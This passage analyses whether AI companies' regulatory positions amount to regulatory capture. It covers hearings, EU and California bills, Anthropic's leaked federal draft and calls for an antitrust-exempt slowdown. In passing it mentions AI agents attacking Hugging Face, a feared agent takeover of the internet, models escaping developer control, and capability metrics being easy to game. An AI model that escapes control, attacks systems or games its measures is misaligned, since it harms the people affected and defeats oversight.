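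AI companies also make their case to lawmakers at congressional hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It argues that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and that they used familiar ideas about progress to make some kinds of regulation seem unworkable or even un-American. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong if this means that they spoke for AI companies. The witnesses included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the AI critic Gary Marcus, and the last hearing featured former insiders who criticised the companies they had left. The transcripts also can't show which arguments persuaded senators.

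Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that safety research may also help companies avoid regulation. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, technical claims about safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, if a company designs the test for a dangerous ability, officials may rely on that test instead of writing their own. This is an argument about how influence could work. The same test might also give legislators something practical to put into law, and it matters who can change the test later.

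*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, although they have often turned existing regulation to their advantage. It expects a central AI regulator to face pressure from other groups too, such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, whose work AI might replace. People who want less AI of any kind could then capture the regulator, which would harm the leading developers as well.

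### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

OpenAI made the clearest request for a barrier to entry. In May 2023, at the first of the hearings Leach studied, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licences for highly capable models the same month.

Altman also told the senators that new laws should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. OpenAI repeated this in an essay a few days later, arguing that models below a significant capability threshold should need neither licences nor audits. A small start-up would therefore not have needed a licence, which answers the simplest accusation of regulatory capture. But a company like OpenAI loses customers mainly to rivals with models about as good as its own, and those rivals would have had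 to wait for the agency's approval. OpenAI would have needed approval too, so it would have gained only if it got its licences sooner or already had a strong product on sale while others waited.

OpenAI had taken a different approach in Europe, where it sent EU officials a paper on the draft AI Act in September 2022. *Time* obtained the paper and published it in June 2023. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Classifying it as high-risk would have brought strict legal requirements. The forum essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes this as lobbying to water down the law.

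The final act did not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk, but gave them separate duties. That is close to what OpenAI wanted, but other large companies had made similar arguments, and the paper does not show how much difference it made.

OpenAI could consistently favour strict rules for powerful future systems and light ones for GPT-3, though that combination also suited a company already selling GPT-3. But OpenAI did not stay consistent. It had asked for licensing when no bill to create it was close to passing. Two years later, in May 2025, Altman, its chief executive, told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead.

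The European negotiations also show that new companies can have influence. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently brought up Mistral, a French start-up founded in 2023. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser at Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from some of the act's requirements. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The final act kept binding duties but partially exempted open-weight models, which Mistral publishes. Mistral was an entrant using political connections to reduce its own regulatory burden, the reverse of Stigler's airline example.

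### California's two bills

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, was a harder test of the companies' support for regulation. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so an ordinary start-up would have had no duties under it. Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

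OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, all opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony. Still, a company that wanted heavy regulation to shield it from competition would probably have tried to improve a bill like this one instead of opposing it.

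In July 2024 Anthropic told Wiener it would support the bill if he amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies that caused a catastrophe rather than enforce detailed precautions beforehand, and it objected to creating a new state agency. Wiener made several of the changes Anthropic wanted. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

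Anthropic had made SB 1047 weaker. In a post on X in December 2026, Amodei defended the company's record on that bill and later ones. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the post, summarises his defence as a pragmatic one, in which Anthropic pushed for the strictest rules it thought could become law. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company weakened a bill to save it or to suit itself. Newsom's veto gives Amodei's explanation some support, because even the weaker version was too strong for him to sign.

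A year later Wiener tried again with SB 53, the transparency law now in force. Anthropic became the first large AI company to back it, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that the company said it would have preferred federal rules, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them.

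In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". This is almost exactly the motive the former congressional staffer described. Anthropic also gave a public-spirited reason, that without a law, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. A company that wants to keep publishing its safety tests has good reason to want its rivals to publish theirs, and the public benefits too if the tests are worth publishing. In the same endorsement, Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies.

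OpenAI made a milder request in August 2025, when it wrote to Governor Newsom that California should treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to work with a federal safety body. This would have spared companies some duplicate paperwork and let a voluntary agreement take the place of a state law.

The companies have continued to disagree. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill because it "raises the bar on AI safety". OpenAI objected to the bill's language on AI and suggested a requirement more like the one in Illinois. These disagreements are evidence against any theory that the leading developers act as a cartel.

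Legislatures have mostly passed bills the companies could accept. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills had made little progress, while more modest bills that mirrored industry practice had become law. Lobbying is one possible reason. Another is that legislators facing an unfamiliar technology copied practices they knew to be workable.

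### Lobbying budgets and campaign money

Companies must report their spending on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though this covered every issue it lobbied on. Companies must name the bills and subjects their lobbyists discussed but need not say which side they took, so the reports are good evidence that lobbying has grown but reveal little about what the companies wanted.

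In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee that favours a single national framework over separate state laws. The committee said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, and the *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that it planned to spend $65 million on them.

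On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. The group is a nonprofit and does not have to disclose its donors, so the figure comes from Anthropic. Announced totals can include money promised but not yet paid, and they leave out later donations in the campaign.

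These early sums suggest that the side wanting fewer state rules had several times as much money. RAISE placed its main duties on the largest developers, and a senior executive of one of them helped fund the campaign against the bill's sponsor, which the simplest capture theory would not predict.

### The bill that Anthropic drafted

By 2026 the companies were proposing whole regulatory systems. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework the same month. It proposed giving governments the power to block models and basing penalties on a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

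Anthropic had also defended state laws in public. In June 2025 Amodei wrote a *New York Times* essay opposing a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. A year later the company asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been giving congressional offices a confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's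 escape from its developer's control.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, as Hashim explains. It would have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. American judges ordinarily weigh the public interest before they issue such an order, so they might consider that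 harm anyway. But a law that lists only the harms of blocking a model could make them more reluctant to issue the order.

The word "imminent" might have mattered just as much. Suppose an evaluator found that a model could guide a novice through six months of work on a dangerous virus. The developer could argue that the risk was serious but not imminent because nobody was known to have started, and a judge who agreed would have to leave the model on sale.

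Critics also doubted that the evaluators would be strict. The draft set no standards for them and let them certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, either for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

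The preemption clause in Anthropic's draft drew the most criticism. It would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, much as the FRONTIER Act would, while leaving child safety laws in place. It would also have gone further than that act by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on the grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research.

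Anthropic had reason to fear unchecked government power, because earlier in the year an export-control directive from the Trump administration had led it to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline for everyone. Requiring officials to convince a judge before they take a model down would protect developers of any size from political punishment. Mowshowitz takes this danger seriously and calls the government's handling of Fable 5 terrible. But he would still let officials act first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. A short emergency order followed by a prompt hearing would address much of both concerns.

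Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson said it represented the June framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Within days, as criticism from safety advocates grew, the company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill. He said the casualty and damage thresholds came directly from California law, and he promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He also said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation in some way, so preemption was partly a way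 to win their votes. Mowshowitz replied that a first draft signals what its author would accept, so Anthropic had offered a compromise before anyone had made it negotiate.

In his December 7 post on X, Amodei conceded that the document should not have looked like a finished bill and that its preemption clause was too broad, according to 凤凰网科技. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the text and said his team had gone beyond its intended task.

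| | Anthropic's public position, June 2026 | The draft it gave to Congress | Amodei's position, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | For a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Only for a narrow set of imminent risks, with a court's approval | Supports delaying or blocking releases on safety grounds |
| State laws | No override without a rigorous federal law | Overrides state frontier laws and state powers to suspend a model | Federal law mainly as a minimum that states may exceed |
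| Outside checks | Mandatory independent tests | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom developers may pay | Mandatory tests and audits, plus evaluators with access like that of employees |

His account may well be accurate, since chief executives do not read everything their lobbyists circulate. But it is hard to reconcile with the October statement, in which the company presented the draft as its own policy. Its accuracy also matters little to the legislators who received the draft, because they had every reason to think it described what Anthropic wanted. The promised revisions came only after Politico published the text. If the draft had stayed confidential, Congress might have used it as a starting point without hearing from critics.

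The draft would have done little to keep small competitors out, assuming it kept the framework's financial test. Anthropic would have had to pay for evaluations. Its main benefits would have been that it no longer faced separate state laws on catastrophic risk and that federal officials would have had difficulty proving a case for stopping one of its models.

### The direction of the requests

| Company | Rule | Position | Likely commercial effect |
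|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal licensing, 2023 | Proposed it, then opposed prior approval in 2025 | Could have slowed rivals near the frontier |
| OpenAI | EU AI Act | Asked the EU not to treat GPT-3 as high-risk in itself | Lower costs for its own product |
| Mistral | EU AI Act | Sought an exemption | Lower costs for an entrant |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | SB 1047 | Opposed | No new duties or liability |
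| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support | Less legal risk, with some duties for it and its largest rivals |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Supported | Little extra cost, while large rivals must match its disclosures |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Asked California to accept federal or EU commitments instead | Fewer separate state duties |
| Anthropic | Its own federal draft, 2026 | Proposed it, then promised to revise it | New evaluation costs, but protection from state laws and from blocking orders |

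Only the 2023 licensing proposal closely fits Stigler's theory, and OpenAI did not stick to it. Most of the other requests would have weakened a rule, narrowed it or replaced it with something easier to satisfy. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the former staffer's idea of a company that wants its own practices made compulsory. The record therefore supports the charge of corrosive capture better than the charge that companies want regulation to shut out small rivals. These were attempts at influence, however, and not all of them succeeded.

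Published letters could be misleading, because a company that wanted a barrier to entry would have good reason to ask for it privately. But in the two cases where confidential documents leaked, OpenAI's paper on the AI Act and Anthropic's draft bill, the company had asked for less regulation in private than it was advocating in public. Two leaks are a small sample, and neither involved a request for permission to coordinate with competitors. Such coordination could restrict competition even without a licensing agency.

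## The call for a coordinated slowdown and an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 Amodei asked for permission to agree with rivals on how fast they would all improve their products, which competition law usually forbids. Critics treated the request as evidence of regulatory capture. That charge is easier to test here than in most cases, because a slowdown meant to protect the leading companies would need different rules from one meant to reduce danger.

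### The proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

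His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though it would be hard to check whether those governments kept their word.

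Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He thought government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that by mid-September Altman also agreed that development needed to slow down.

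In November Amodei turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law based on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier

The speed limit might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

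On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to define the limits. A model that consistently gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score means better prediction.

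Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected to using perplexity as the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The choice of measure could favour some companies over others, since a limit on perplexity would probably restrict a company that excels at reinforcement learning less than one that relies on predicting ever more text.

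### What antitrust law forbids and allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are a classic example of a per se violation. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

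Companies might lose even under the rule of reason, because a court could refuse to count safety as a benefit. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, and separate suits by state attorneys general.

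Courts are more tolerant of joint safety standards, such as electrical codes, if the process is fair. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the Sherman Act could apply to their actions. An established industry had used a safety standard to keep out a cheaper substitute, which resembles what Ferguson and Sacks fear from AI companies.

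Sharing safety findings is different from agreeing on a pace of development. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that a training method makes models deceptive, Anthropic can fix its own model and release it whenever it likes. But if the two companies agree not to release stronger models before June, a customer who wants one in April cannot buy it from either.

Companies can also use shared research to disguise a deliberate delay. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls through a research agreement, and they settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on making diesel exhaust cleaner than the law required. An American exemption would not protect AI companies from European competition law.

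Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, supports early-stage joint research that does not needlessly restrict competition in the resulting products. It cites a 1993 statute under which courts must judge joint research by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a joint research project also face ordinary rather than triple damages. The antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law.

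In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which reports the views of several unnamed antitrust experts. Hardly any wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. A company can, for example, ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed agreement. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought regulation in advance was the best policy because the major developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to prevent harm. The Chamber is a business lobby and the sample is small, but these experts showed little interest in helping the largest AI companies.

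The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. The developer then notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and a high risk if they all sign an agreement. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The features that make a pause credible, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

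| What companies might do | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Slow down without any agreement | Little or none |
| Jointly ask Congress to require a slowdown | Little, because the law protects lobbying |
| Share findings about dangerous behaviour | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Set a common testing standard | Low to moderate, depending on how fair the process is |
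| Each hire the same auditor, with power to trigger pauses | Moderate to high |
| Sign an agreement to stop or slow development | High |
| Obey a statute that requires them to slow down | Little or none |

The second row is based on a 1961 case in which railroads had campaigned together for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly seeking legislation, even if their aim is to harm a rival. AI companies can therefore ask the government together for a compulsory slowdown without an exemption, and would need one only to arrange a slowdown themselves.

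Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, which said officials had known of and approved their price-support scheme. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though unlikely soon. The agencies could also issue new guidance, and they have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. An earlier article in Lawfare suggested that the agencies use such guidance to promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. That would help with joint research more than with a binding slowdown.

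### The opponents

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded within days of Amodei's essay. He said companies were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" if they also wanted an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

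Ferguson has a good economic reason to worry about the combination. Companies that agree to slow down will lose customers to any outsider that keeps going, so an agreement to limit output is profitable only if outsiders cannot enter or expand quickly. A licensing system could keep them out. But his description is less accurate for the rules Anthropic has publicly proposed, because they exempt start-ups and apply mainly to the largest developers.

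The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", business slang for protecting a company from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 also reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad" exemption. This is more worrying than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Permission to coordinate development schedules comes close to authorising a cartel, which companies would find hard to form if they were only allowed to discuss a dangerous training method.

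Sacks argues that a company that thinks AI is moving too fast can slow down on its own, without an exemption or a new law. According to Axios, he also called the November plan regulatory capture.

Some critics on the left want the government to do more but reject the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but he also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. Karpf points out that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He cites Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, and argues that the Federal Trade Commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause.

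Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors can do their jobs because the government forces banks to admit them. This is a good argument against a voluntary scheme, but Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory.

### Congress and the consumer lawsuit

Some senators had taken up the idea before Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 they secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. Congress treats this bill as one it must pass, so legislators often add measures to it that might fail on their own. It is a poor place to settle a dispute about capture, because few people outside Congress will notice a short clause in such a long bill. Congress had not enacted an exemption when consumers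 sued the companies in September.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business that Musk merged into SpaceX. Their class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, claims the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. It seeks triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged coordination. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs say the slowdown could harm paying AI subscribers.

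The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Two days after Amodei wrote that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day Chris Lehane, who runs policy at OpenAI, said its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and they argue that he asked for a waiver because he knew the plan was risky under antitrust law. Stan notes that they do not allege that the companies' fears about safety are fake.

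The case is weaker than this sequence makes it look. Section 1 requires an agreement, and companies do not make one merely by publishing similar opinions. Lehane's statement is the best evidence, but the companies could have been working on shared tests or research, which may well be legal. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies slowed down and that subscribers lost something as a result. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the case appears to be pending.

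The suit supports one of Amodei's claims. If companies can face triple damages after discussing a slowdown in public, their lawyers have reason to be cautious, and he did not invent the legal problem to obtain a favour. But the suit does not show that an exemption is the right solution.

### Whether a common pace would freeze the ranking

Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability and a challenger's scores 88. Each company normally gains 4 points a month, so the challenger is three months behind. The table compares three ways to slow the companies down.

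| Rule | Leader's score after 6 months | Challenger's score after 6 months | How far behind the challenger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 124 | 112 | 3 months |
| Both may gain only 2 points a month | 112 | 100 | 6 months |
| Only the leader is limited to 2 points a month | 112 | 112 | Level |
| Neither may pass 110 | 110 | 110 | Level |

A uniform speed limit preserves the ranking and doubles the time the challenger needs to match each of the leader's models. If Ball is right that a model earns most of its money before competitors catch up, the leader would profit from each model for longer and would need to develop only half as many. Under the other two rules, the leader loses its advantage.

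Amodei has said he prefers a rule like the one in the third row. In his August reply to Baker, he wrote that a rule should limit the pace of the best models without holding back companies that are catching up. He said this would hurt frontier companies and help challengers, including developers of open-weight models. But in September he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant that no frontier company would lose ground to another. Still, a rule that lets challengers catch up must reduce the leaders' commercial advantage, so legislators should ask which version of the rule he wants.

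The 60-to-90-day wait would help or hurt the leaders depending on what it covered. If every developer had to wait, a challenger three months behind would start its own wait three months later and remain three months behind. If the rule covered only models more capable than any already on sale, the challenger could use the time to catch up.

OpenAI's proposal resembles the last row, because developers would bunch up below each limit. But they might not pass it at the same time. A company with hundreds of safety researchers could demonstrate adequate safeguards sooner than a small rival, especially if it had helped decide what counts as adequate.

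A slowdown could also be profitable even if it kept no one out of the market. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $5 billion and keep their customers, each saves $5 billion, but a company that cuts alone may lose more than that in sales. Airlines faced the same problem when they competed by adding flights, and in 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board let American, TWA and United agree to cut flights on some major routes. AI developers might save less because they have already committed to some of their computing costs.

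Companies that did not take part might gain the most commercially. Open-weight developers in China could win customers while the American companies held back, and Amodei's third step may take years or fail. He also wants to keep American export controls on China, which would limit how much Chinese developers gain. Those controls have a national security purpose, but they would also make a slowdown less costly for American companies.

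### Whether a company can slow down alone

Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone without breaking Section 1, but this may not achieve much. If the second-best developer is three months behind, a pause by the leader can delay the next, more capable model by about three months at most, because the second developer will then catch up and keep going. Felstead notes that Anthropic has said pausing alone would mainly change who is in front. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause, and no developer paused.

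A developer that slows down alone can still reduce the risk from its own models. Suppose each of three developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year, and that a developer can halve its chance by slowing down. If one slows down, the total risk falls from about 3% to 2.5%. If all three do, it falls to 1.5%. But if only one slows down, and the other two win its customers and speed up until each has a 1.25% chance, the total returns to about 3%. The race model discussed earlier gives a reason to expect some of this, although a rival might also respond to one developer's restraint by becoming more careful.

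A company that sincerely wants less risk could reasonably refuse to slow down alone and still ask for a joint slowdown, but a company that wanted a cartel would say the same thing. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators before its rivals did is better evidence of sincerity, because it accepted some intrusion without any guarantee that rivals would do the same. Still, admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model.

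### What companies with a single motive would have asked for

| Feature of the request | Only safety | Only protection | What the companies requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace | A public authority | The leading companies | Amodei wanted company coordination in September and a law in November. OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to agree on limits |
| Who slows down | Developers of the most dangerous models | All developers, or mainly challengers | Amodei prefers to limit only the best models |
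| Who checks | Outsiders with legal powers | No one from outside | Amodei wants compulsory embedded evaluators |
| Antitrust permission | None, or a narrow and temporary waiver | A broad and lasting exemption | Amodei wanted a narrow waiver. Law360 reported requests for a broad exemption |

Amodei's published proposals fit a safety motive better than a protectionist one. A company that wanted only protection from competition would have little reason to invite evaluators into its offices or let challengers catch up, and it would be unwise to announce a cartel in a published essay. The November outline is especially hard to explain as a bid for protection, because a law limiting the pace of AI development would largely remove the need for an antitrust exemption.

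A company that wanted only safety could have started by asking Congress for a compulsory limit, and Anthropic and its rivals were free to do so together. Their best reason for also seeking an antitrust waiver is speed. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, companies may need to coordinate before Congress can pass a detailed statute. That would justify a temporary waiver, with government officials present and a public record of what the companies agreed, but not a broad exemption that continued after Congress had acted.

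Anthropic's conduct in October also counts against the most generous reading of its call for a slowdown. A month after that call, it was circulating a draft bill that would have made it hard for the government to block a model. Amodei later distanced himself from the text, but someone who believed that agents might soon take over the internet should have wanted the government to have more power to stop them. There was less reason to trust OpenAI with an exemption, since it had begun working with its rivals before Congress or an agency had set any terms.

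To distinguish the two motives, Congress could propose a mandatory limit on the most capable models, with no antitrust exemption and no limit on companies that are catching up. A company that mainly wanted protection from competition would probably oppose this. One that mainly wanted safety should accept it, although it might reasonably object to a badly chosen measure of capability or to a limit that let foreign developers take the lead.

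## How AI companies behave under voluntary commitments

While Congress debates such limits, American developers of frontier AI mostly decide for themselves how safe a model must be. Their conduct is therefore the most direct evidence of whether competition and concern for reputation make them careful enough.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become law.

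Even supporters of the accord disagreed about what it had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The White House announced no way of enforcing the promises. Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The commission has often sued companies for breaking their published privacy promises, which it treats as deceiving customers, and it could try the same with a safety promise. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the "Super Intelligence Force", the task force that Trump announced in early October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force (Carter,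 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on.

| Commitment | Date agreed in December | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking | Timetable by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
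| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems | December 31, 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
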